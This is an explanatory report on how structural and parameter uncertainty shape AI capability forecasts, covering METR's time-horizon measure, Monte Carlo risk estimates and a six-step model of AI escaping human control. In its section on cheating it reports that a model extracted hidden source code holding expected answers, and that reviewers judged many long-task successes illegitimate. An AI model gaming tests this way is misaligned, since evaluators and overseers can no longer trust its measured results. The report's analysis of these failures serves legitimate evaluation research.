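# Structural and parameter uncertainty in AI forecasts used for policy

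## What an AI forecast is made of and where it can be wrong

An AI forecast is an estimate of what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by some future date, or of the effects they will have on research, jobs, security or energy use. Several kinds of institution plan with such estimates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI companies, have safety frameworks that call for stronger safeguards once a model has certain dangerous capabilities, so they need some idea of when that will happen. Regulators face the same question, for instance under the EU's Code of Practice, which defines tiers of risk mainly by what a model can do. Government planners in the United States are the main readers for whom Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the field for RAND, a policy research organisation.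 (Language models drafted most of that review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

An AI forecast used for policy is made in four steps, and an error in any of them carries through to the result. Forecasters measure capability, choose a model of how that measurement changes over time, connect levels of capability to effects in the world, and write a statement for a decision-maker.

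Much current work starts from the time horizon, a measure that the AI testing organisation METR developed. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Sarma and colleagues report that in December 2025 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. Roughly, the model succeeded at half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long, though it may need far less time itself. The figure is itself an estimate from METR's own statistical model.

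*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a simple way to forecast when an AI could do all the coding work of an AI company. The method is to extend METR's time-horizon graph exponentially, guess the time horizon an AI would need for that work, and find the year when the trend reaches it. The group treats this only as a starting point. Growth in chips and investment may slow, which would bend the curve down, and AI may speed up AI research, which would bend it up. The guess about the required horizon is a separate weakness, because even a perfect record of past horizons would not settle it.

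Forecasters most often misunderstand each other about when AI capabilities will lead to effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or security. When American factories electrified, the productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, so the lag for AI may differ. Still, a computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at human level) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Even answers from a single group can seem contradictory. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that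 outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### Wrong numbers, wrong equations and changes of pace

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in a model whose form the forecaster takes as given. For example, the model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organisation Forethought, has three main parameters. One is the initial speed-up in software progress once AI systems can automate AI research, which Forethought put at 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8. This range is wide, but it doesn't include uncertainty about whether research works the way the model's equations describe.

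That reader's doubt is structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which variables, equations and causal links a model should contain. One structural question is whether the time horizon grows exponentially, with every doubling taking equally long, or superexponentially, with each doubling quicker than the last. Another is how to represent AI's contribution to AI research. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2025, its median date for the full automation of coding moved roughly three to five years later. According to the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the changes to the model shifted the group's views more than the new data did. This is one team's experience with one model, though the team had good data by the standards of the field.

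Progress can also jump or change speed. A discontinuity is a sudden jump in a measured quantity, much larger than its earlier trend would produce in the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the time horizon is four hours and has been doubling every seven months. On that trend it would be eight hours seven months later, but the next model reaches 64 hours. The three extra doublings equal 21 months of progress at the old rate. If the old rate then resumes, every later milestone arrives 21 months earlier than the original trend implied.

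A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, as distinct from a single step. If doublings begin to take four months instead of seven, the horizon grows 64-fold in two years, compared with about elevenfold at the old rate. The error in the forecast keeps growing, so a milestone three doublings away comes nine months early and one ten doublings away comes 30 months early. A planner cannot tell from one surprising result whether it reflects a trend break or a single step.

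Deep uncertainty exists when analysts cannot agree on the model or on the probabilities to put into it. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes in its definition disagreement about how to value the outcomes. One example is the arrival of AGI, where Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

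An earlier version of this idea comes from economics. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. An insurer deals in risk because it can group many similar cases and count how they turn out. When a situation is close to unique, there is no such group to count. Knight also noticed that people facing a single decision turn their opinions into odds anyway, and then regard those odds like any other probability. Forecasters who put 50% on AGI by a given year are doing this. The number may be a useful summary of what they believe, but there are no past cases of AGI from which to calculate it.

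### How much of the spread comes from structure

Statisticians have long had good methods for uncertain parameters, but Draper (1995) complained in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* that uncertain structure got less attention. He divided a model into its structural assumptions and its parameters, which have meaning only given those assumptions. He wrote that analysts commonly searched the data for the best structure and then proceeded as if it were known to be correct. In *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference*, Chatfield (1995) judged that uncertainty about the model was likely to be more serious than the sources of uncertainty that statisticians had studied far more. He warned that ignoring it leads to prediction intervals (ranges with a stated probability, such as 95%) that are too narrow.

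Searching for a model structure can itself make noise look like a strong pattern. Draper cites a simulation study in which Adams tried 114 strategies for building a regression model on data in which the outcome was unrelated to the predictors. The p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a fit at least as good, should have averaged 0.5. Every strategy that used a standard automatic procedure to select the variables gave an average below 0.01.

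The law of total variance shows what a forecaster leaves out by settling on one model. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If several models each give a distribution for the same quantity, then:

total variance = average variance within models + variance between the models' means

If model *i* has weight *wᵢ*, mean *μᵢ* and standard deviation *σᵢ*, and *μ* is the weighted mean of all the models, the total variance is Σ*wᵢσᵢ*² + Σ*wᵢ*(*μᵢ* − *μ*)². The first sum is the variance within models, which includes parameter uncertainty and any randomness each model allows for. The second sum is the variance between models, which is the structural uncertainty, and anyone who uses a single model sets it to zero.

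In an invented example, three equally weighted models predict a milestone for 2028, 2031 and 2040, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. The variance within each model is 2² = 4. The three dates are 5, 2 and 7 years from their mean of 2033, so the variance between models is (25 + 4 + 49)/3 = 26. The total variance is 4 + 26 = 30, and structural uncertainty accounts for 87% of it. The combined forecast has a standard deviation of about 5.5 years, compared with 2 years for each model alone.

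For a planner, the differences between models matter most in the tail of the forecast. If each model's distribution is a normal curve, the 2031 model alone gives a chance of about 2% that the milestone comes after 2035, while the three models together give about 34%. Better parameter estimates would hardly narrow the combined forecast. Halving every model's standard deviation to one year lowers the combined standard deviation only from 5.5 to 5.2 years. Dropping the 2040 model lowers it to 2.5 years, but only by ignoring the possibility that the 2040 model is right.

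Draper describes a case from 1980, when the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices as an aid to policy. They ran ten econometric models under 12 scenarios, each with different assumptions about supply, demand and growth. Their final report concentrated on one "reference" scenario, though it warned readers not to treat the results as a forecast. Averaging the ten models under that scenario gives about $39 a barrel for 1986, with 90% limits of about $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper quotes an estimate that governments and companies invested some $500 billion in the early 1980s based on forecasts like these.

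The forecast was wrong despite using ten models, because all ten ran on the same assumptions about the world. One of the 11 other scenarios was fairly close to what happened, but anyone who relied on the reference chart gave it zero weight. The analysts had recorded the uncertainty in their report, but these readers did not take it into account.

Draper then redid the calculation, weighting all 12 scenarios and allowing for error in each model's predictions. Differences between scenarios and differences between models each accounted for about 40% of the variance, and prediction error for about 20%. The 90% range became $20 to $92. He argued that decision-makers would have hedged far more if they had seen this forecast, and that everything needed to produce it was available in 1980. That seems right, and the wider range reflected the experts' knowledge more accurately. But the forecast was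 still a poor guide to 1986, because its median stayed at $39 and the true price fell just below its 1st percentile of $14.

### Why the border is relative

Draper notes that the same model can often be split into structure and parameters in more than one way. A technique he calls continuous model expansion depends on this. The analyst places the original equation in a larger family of equations and adds a parameter whose value determines which member of the family is used.

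A forecaster can sometimes replace a choice between equations with a range for one number, and treat that number like any other uncertain parameter. For example, the time horizon *H* might grow at the rate *r* × *H*ᵃ, where *r* is a positive constant. Each doubling then takes 2¹⁻ᵃ times as long as the one before. Growth is exponential if the exponent *a* is 1. An exponent of 1.1 makes each doubling about 7% shorter than the last, and an exponent of 0.9 makes it about 7% longer. If the first doubling takes seven months, ten doublings take about 52 months with an exponent of 1.1, 70 months with 1 and 98 months with 0.9.

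The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter that governs whether successive doublings get easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this parameter could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The paper criticizes the model as far too sensitive to this parameter and offers an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33. Whether or not that criticism is right, a technical appendix would list the 21-year difference as parameter uncertainty, although it comes from not knowing the shape of the curve.

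The line between parameter and structural uncertainty is also unclear in climate economics. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, Cai (2025) reviews models that join the climate to the economy. He treats the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon in the atmosphere (likely 2.5 to 4 °C) as an uncertain parameter. He treats the replacement of the whole climate component in the latest version of DICE, the best-known of these models, as a structural matter. But his examples of uncertain parameters also include Martin Weitzman's proposal to add a new term to the equation for climate damage, so that 6 °C of warming destroys half of output. Adding a term changes the form of the equation, so this uncertainty could be classed as either parameter or structural.

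Structural uncertainty can be converted into parameter uncertainty only for alternatives that someone has thought of. The exponent above covers faster and slower growth, but no value of it makes the horizon level off at a ceiling, or makes progress stall for three years and then resume. Draper invokes Cromwell's rule, by which a possibility with a prior probability of zero keeps a probability of zero, whatever the data show.

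Giving every possible statistical model some weight does not work, Draper explains, because the space of possible models grows exponentially with the number of observations, much faster than the information available to distinguish between them. With ten yes-or-no observations, the usual assumption that each is independent and has the same chance of a yes leaves one number to estimate. Without that assumption, there are more than a thousand. A forecaster who fits a curve to a few dozen AI models therefore cannot rely on the data to identify the right curve among all conceivable ones. Draper recommends looking for plausible structures that would give a very different answer, so that the set of models at least covers a wide range of plausible answers.

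Some forecasters adjust a model's output by hand to allow for the remaining uncertainty. Eli Lifland, who worked on the AI Futures Project's model, gets a median of late 2030 for fully automated coding when he runs it with his own settings. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* he moves this to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He also moves the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar correction to the group's previous model, from December 2028 to 2030, and thinks in hindsight that the later date looks better. The size of such a correction is a matter of judgement, and another forecaster using the same model could reasonably choose a different one.

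## Carrying uncertain numbers through a fixed model

Once forecasters have settled on a model's equations, they usually handle its uncertain numbers with Monte Carlo simulation, drawing many random values for the inputs to get a distribution of outputs. Health economists use this method to judge whether treatments are worth their cost, and forecasters use it to simulate AI timelines.

Suppose a regulator wants to estimate how much people lose each year to phone scammers who use AI to imitate a relative's voice. Her model multiplies the number of calls, the share that succeed and the average loss per victim. If her best guesses (invented here) are one million calls, a 1% success rate and $1,000 per victim, the estimated loss is $10 million.

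She first replaces each best guess with a distribution. If she thinks each number could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way, she might put a 90% chance on the number of calls lying between about 333,000 and 3 million. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal curve, suits these inputs because it makes a tripling as likely as a fall to one third. A computer then draws one value for each input, multiplies the three and records the loss. After thousands of repetitions, she sorts the losses and reads off the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the inputs are independent, these are about $1.5 million and $67 million.

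The median loss is still $10 million, but the mean is nearly $20 million because a few very large losses raise it. A regulator who ran the model once on her best guesses would underestimate the expected loss by nearly half.

More draws make these figures more stable, but not more accurate as a description of fraud. With 5,000 draws, the standard error of a probability near 50% is about 0.7 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of draws would halve that error but leave the regulator just as uncertain about the success rate.

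### Which inputs matter most

Sensitivity analysis ranks the inputs by how much they affect the output. Suppose the regulator knows the number of calls to within a factor of 1.5, the average loss to within a factor of 2 and the success rate to within a factor of 5. When independent inputs are multiplied, the variances of their logarithms add, so she can calculate each input's share of the total variance. The success rate accounts for about 80%, the average loss for 15% and the number of calls for 5%.

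Her estimate of total losses is uncertain by a factor of 6. Learning the exact success rate would cut that to 2.2, while learning the exact number of calls would cut it only to 5.8, so she should pay for research on the success rate. But this ranking depends on the ranges she chose. If her range for the number of calls is too narrow, the analysis will understate how much that number matters.

### When the inputs move together

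The calculation so far assumed that a high value for one input does not make a high value for another more likely. This assumption is doubtful for fraud, because a better voice-cloning tool could raise the number of calls, the success rate and the loss per victim together.

Suppose again that each of the three inputs is uncertain by a factor of 3. If they are independent, high and low draws partly cancel. The spread on the logarithmic scale then grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7. If the inputs are perfectly correlated, nothing cancels and the factor is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. In general, if *n* inputs are each uncertain by a factor *f*, and the logarithms of every pair have a correlation of *ρ*, the product is uncertain by a factor of *f* raised to the power √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*). For the three inputs here, a correlation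 of 0.5 gives a factor of about 15.

With perfect correlation, the regulator's 90% interval runs from $370,000 to $270 million. The mean rises from nearly $20 million to about $74 million, and the chance of losses above $100 million rises from about 2% to 13%. The median and the three input distributions do not change. Dependence can also narrow the range. For example, if banks respond to a surge in calls with better checks, the success rate falls as the number of calls rises.

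### A simulated risk of catastrophe

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the chance that an AI system escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. Bates, who has a background in health economics, entered the essay in a 2022 competition run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that wanted its views on AI challenged. The fund's central estimate was 15%, and it had said that a figure below 3% would considerably change its plans.

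The essay's data come from a survey of 42 readers of online communities interested in AI risk, so its numbers illustrate a method rather than provide a current estimate of the risk. The essay won a third prize in a successor to the competition, which another grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (2023), later ran. Schukraft (2023) explained in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and questions whether governments should use any such estimate, though it does not object to the forecasting as an academic activity.

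The equation came from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who divided the route to catastrophe into six steps. Each step has a probability given that the earlier ones have happened, and the risk is the product of the six probabilities. Bates asked for these probabilities on the assumption that someone invents AGI. "Aligned" in the second step means that a system's goals match what people intend.

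| Step, given the ones before it | Average of all 42 | Average of 14 self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
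| This grows until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |

For each run of the simulation, Bates picked one person's answer at random, separately for each of the six questions, and multiplied the six answers. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. After 5,000 runs, the headline estimate was about 1.6%. Slightly more than half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, which is the basis for the essay's claim that a risk below 3% is more likely than not. About 5% of the runs gave a risk of 50% or more.

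Many runs come out low because a single low answer makes the product small, and no later answer can raise it again. Six answers of 60% give a risk of 4.7%. With four answers of 60% and one of 10%, the risk is only 1.3% even if the sixth answer is 100%.

### Where the 1.6% comes from

Much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average rather than from accounting for uncertainty. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by converting each simulated risk *p* to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), averaging the logarithms of the odds, and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 risks was 9.65%.

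Someone who has to bet or set a budget needs the ordinary mean. If there is an even chance that the risk is 1% and an even chance that it is 50%, the overall probability of catastrophe is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. In the essay's own results, the 5% of runs with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is already more than the headline figure.

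For independent draws, the mean of a product equals the product of the means, so simulating uncertainty about the steps could not have changed the ordinary mean probability of catastrophe. When a reader pointed this out, Bates multiplied the ordinary averages of the six sets of answers and got 9.74%. The small difference from the simulation's mean is probably due to missing answers.

Bates replied that the geometric mean was a reasonable way to combine forecasts, and that the distribution mattered more than any average of it. The second point is a good one, because a funder might want very different strategies for a world where the risk is 1% and a world where it is 50%, and would pay to find out which world it is in. To see what research would help most, Bates compared the answers behind the runs with a risk below 3% with those behind the runs above 35%. Among the steps that concern loss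 of control, the fifth, whether people could contain a misbehaving system, separated the two groups best. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, and it can help a funder decide what research to support. But it treats each random combination of answers as a possible world, and a spread of answers may show only that people disagree.

The simulation also drew each answer independently, which matters if some people are optimistic about every step and others are pessimistic about every step. If one respondent gives 10% for all six steps and another gives 99%, multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation instead picks one of the two answers at random for each step, the mean falls to 2.6%, because nearly every run includes at least one 10% answer.

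The effect was milder in the survey. When Bates kept each person's six answers together, the ordinary mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Whether to keep the answers together depends on why they are correlated. The forecaster should do so if people rate every step as less likely because they expect slow progress, but there is more of a case for treating the answers as independent if some respondents simply pick low numbers.

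A few extreme answers also had a lot of influence. Dropping the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question raised the headline figure from 1.6% to about 7%.

### A different order of events

One commenter objected mainly to the equation in Carlsmith's model, which requires six things to go wrong in a row. People who are unsure tend to give answers near 50%, and six answers of 50% make the risk 1.6%. If catastrophe is instead treated as the default, which humanity avoids only if six things go right, the same answers make the risk 98.4%. The commenter thought that either result would be badly biased, and that a headline of 1.6% was misleading when it came from only one of these structures.

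Bates agreed that structural uncertainty deserved investigation but said that it would take another essay. Bates also pointed out that the competition asked only about AI that escapes control, and that a model with more routes to disaster might move some of the probability to deliberate misuse. Bates then narrowed some claims to catastrophes in which AI escapes control. This change answers a complaint about scope, but the 1.6% still depended on a single way of arranging the steps. Bates had searched for alternatives and found eleven models with numbers attached, but these were Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that put different numbers into it.

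The promised essay on structure was an entry in the 2023 contest. Carlsmith's model contains no dates, so it cannot represent a world in which a catastrophe would have happened in 2060 but researchers learn to align AI in 2050. In the essay's model, the outcome depends on which happens first: an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic. Bates drew the dates at random from the survey answers and held the probabilities of the steps fixed at their averages, so that any change in the result would come from the new structure.

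The risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, about a third. The median respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, so the solution would always arrive too late in a model that used only the medians. But about 20% of respondents expected the solution first, and the simulation gave their answers some weight. Humanity's overall prospects improved by less than a third, because part of the probability moved to other disasters.

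The size of the reduction depends on how closely the two dates are linked, because faster AI progress might bring both the catastrophe and the solution forward. In an invented version of the race, the median date is 2055 for catastrophe and 2060 for the solution, and both dates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 years. The solution comes first 41% of the time if the dates are independent, but 23% of the time if their correlation is 0.9.

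Bates did not claim that the new model was generally better than Carlsmith's. The new model treats solving alignment as a single event that reduces the risk to zero, and it assumes that researchers lack time, when the real obstacle could be money or expertise. The one-third reduction is also smaller than the effect of some choices within the first essay, such as whether to keep each person's answers together. The second essay does establish that no set of probabilities drawn for the six steps could have revealed the importance of the order of events, because the original model did not include that order.

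### Paths and equations that nobody put in

Sampling covers only the possibilities that the equations allow. The survey's average answers imply about a 27% chance that the first two steps happen and that someone then deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task. The first essay's model excludes this outcome at its third step. That was a legitimate choice for a question about loss of control, but a policymaker who read 1.6% as the total danger from AI would have missed the risk of deliberate misuse.

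In that case the survey at least showed the path. *What are the odds?* (2025) examines a different model of AI catastrophe, in which several layers of protection would all have to fail. It argues that any such estimate is subject to state-space uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the list of possible states of the world is complete. A forecaster can put a wide distribution on the strength of every layer she has listed and still give no weight to a route that bypasses them all.

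An equation can also be wrong even if every step in it is relevant. Bates acknowledged that the six-step model assumes people will only ever invent one AGI, although containing one system does not guarantee that they will contain the next. If 20 systems each carried an independent risk of 1.6%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 28%. The 5,000 runs would give the same results whether people built one system or 20, because every run uses the equation for one.

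## How the measurement of capability adds its own uncertainty

Forecasters who extend a trend in AI capability usually treat past measurements as given, even when those measurements are estimates. METR's time horizons, for example, come from a statistical model, and errors in its parameters or choice of equation carry over into the forecast, in addition to any errors in the trend line.

### From test results to a time horizon

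METR first estimates how long a person takes to complete each task in a suite, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it usually hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. For other tasks it relies mainly on expert estimates. The version of the suite that METR (2026) released in January, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours.

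An AI model attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In a March 2026 study of its own assumptions, METR gives the formula:

P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the AI model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula simplifies to 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

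Solving for the task length at which the model succeeds with probability *p* gives:

*p*-horizon = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is *h*. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, and the horizon depends heavily on the slope, β. If *h* is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 and about 1.2 hours when β is 0.6. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, imply a slope of about 0.6.

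Two numbers describe the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. METR's January 2026 note on the limitations of the method, written by one of its main designers, points out that a model can end up with a shorter 80% horizon after improving on tasks it rarely completes, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

### What the published interval covers

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, a method that imitates collecting new data by resampling the data at hand. The bootstrap draws task families at random, so some appear more than once and others drop out. It does the same with the tasks in each family and then with the attempts at each task, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

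These intervals are wide. METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 had an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January note's author said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. For Opus 4.6 the estimate is 12 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that range spans about 15 months of progress. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because a set of tasks that happens to favour one model tends to favour the others too.

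The bootstrap shows how much a horizon might have changed if METR had collected a different set of similar tasks. According to the March study, this is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. But every resample uses the same logistic curve and human times, and relies on the assumption that human time is a good measure of difficulty for an AI. The interval therefore leaves out any error in the curve, the times or that assumption.

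### The same results under other assumptions

METR did the March study after finding a mistake in its own code. The fitting procedure included a penalty on β², a form of regularization, which is meant to keep a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a shallower curve through its results reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) records a drop for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.0.

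The study then tested choices that were not mistakes. It focused on Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time. That put it closest to the edge of the suite, where the data constrain the curve least.

Very easy tasks had a surprising influence on the results. A logistic curve implies near-certain success on them, but AI models occasionally fail them. When the curve is fitted, a failure where it gives 99.9% success counts about ten times as heavily as a failure where it gives 50%, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. To show the effect, the study changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this change only added successes, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

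The study tried eleven other ways of fitting the data, including a curve that never exceeds 99.5% success and a rolling average that assumes no particular curve. For Opus 4.6, the estimated 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most of these methods lowered the 50% horizon.

Cross-validation is one way to choose between these methods. The study left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models did best on both measures of error. Estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR does, apparently adds more noise than information. The study's figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 with the shared slope. A shared slope also makes every model's 80% horizon the same fraction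 of its 50% horizon, so the 80% trend is not a separate check on the 50% trend. However, cross-validation only tests predictions for tasks like those in the suite, so it cannot identify the right curve for tasks that take a week.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. About 15% of the suite is public, so AI companies could have trained on those tasks. Leaving them out usually changes a model's 50% horizon by 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five long research tasks. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of them, while Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. The study's tentative explanation is that a handful of tasks has a large effect on the result.

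Noise in the human times is harder to deal with. The study estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. These errors do not cancel out among the longest tasks. Because longer tasks are rarer, a task recorded as taking 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task with an overestimated time than a longer one with an underestimated time. Taking the recorded lengths at face value therefore overstates the capability of a model that solves such tasks.

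To estimate the size of this effect, the study added more noise to the times, tracked how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result suggests cutting the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%. But the method is rough, and the author could not rule out reductions anywhere from 0 to 60%. A simpler check, which counted every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

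| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| One slope, corrected for noisy task lengths | 7 h 51 min |
| METR's method, corrected for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| METR's method, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| METR's method, private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these values lie inside the published interval. But every alternative in the table is below 12 hours, while the interval extends further above 12 hours than below it. Someone who treated the interval as a probability distribution would put too much weight on very long horizons.

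The effect on a forecast depends on whether older models need the same corrections. If every model's horizon shrank in the same proportion as a cut from 12 hours to 7, each milestone would arrive about three months later, assuming the horizon doubles every four months. However, the study found that noisy task lengths made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Correcting for this noise would lower only the most recent horizons and make recent progress look slower. Lee likewise concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

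### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Even if the time people need for each task were measured perfectly, ranking tasks by that time might not rank them by difficulty for an AI. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success on tasks of roughly that length clearly depends a great deal on something other than human time. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

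Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly with the logarithm elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI systems' underlying ability rose at a constant rate, their horizons would grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly after that. A forecaster could mistake this for a change in the pace of progress.

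Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each extra unit always represents the same improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Without such a scale, one can't say that capability is growing exponentially. Forecasters can still predict the time horizon itself, but a steady trend in the horizon need not reflect steady progress in ability.

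Measured time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR reported in a January note that time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, while those for using a computer's visual interface are 40 to 100 times shorter. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with AI success, even though price should roughly track the hours of work. The note's author could not explain why.

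### Cheating and the shortage of long tasks

An AI system can pass a test without doing the task. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software setup. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated 50% horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

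| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

At one doubling every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 18 months of progress. The bootstrap cannot capture this gap because it takes each attempt's score as given. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral choice.

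METR considers none of the three values robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems. That judgement is sensible, but because it rests partly on the trend, a forecaster cannot use it as new evidence that the trend has continued. The measurement problem was not isolated. Metavert cites a May report from METR in which reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

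A few attempts can have such large effects because the suite contains so few long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but The Decoder, a technology news site, counts only five that take 16 hours or more. METR can put an upper limit on a model's horizon only if the suite includes tasks that the model fails. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already considered the enlarged suite nearly saturated. In May it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, and on the same day added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

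### Disputes about the human times

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, rejects the measure altogether. He estimates that in its original study METR had only about three timed attempts per task, mostly by people recruited through its employees' professional networks. METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed, and he thinks this arrangement encouraged most of them to work slowly. They were also unfamiliar with the material, and when METR tried tasks from its own codebase, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired.

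METR did not comment on the article before publication, but elsewhere it concedes that the human times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. The January note defends the rate of growth over several years rather than the horizon of any particular model. If every human time is five times too long, the trend line moves down but its slope stays the same.

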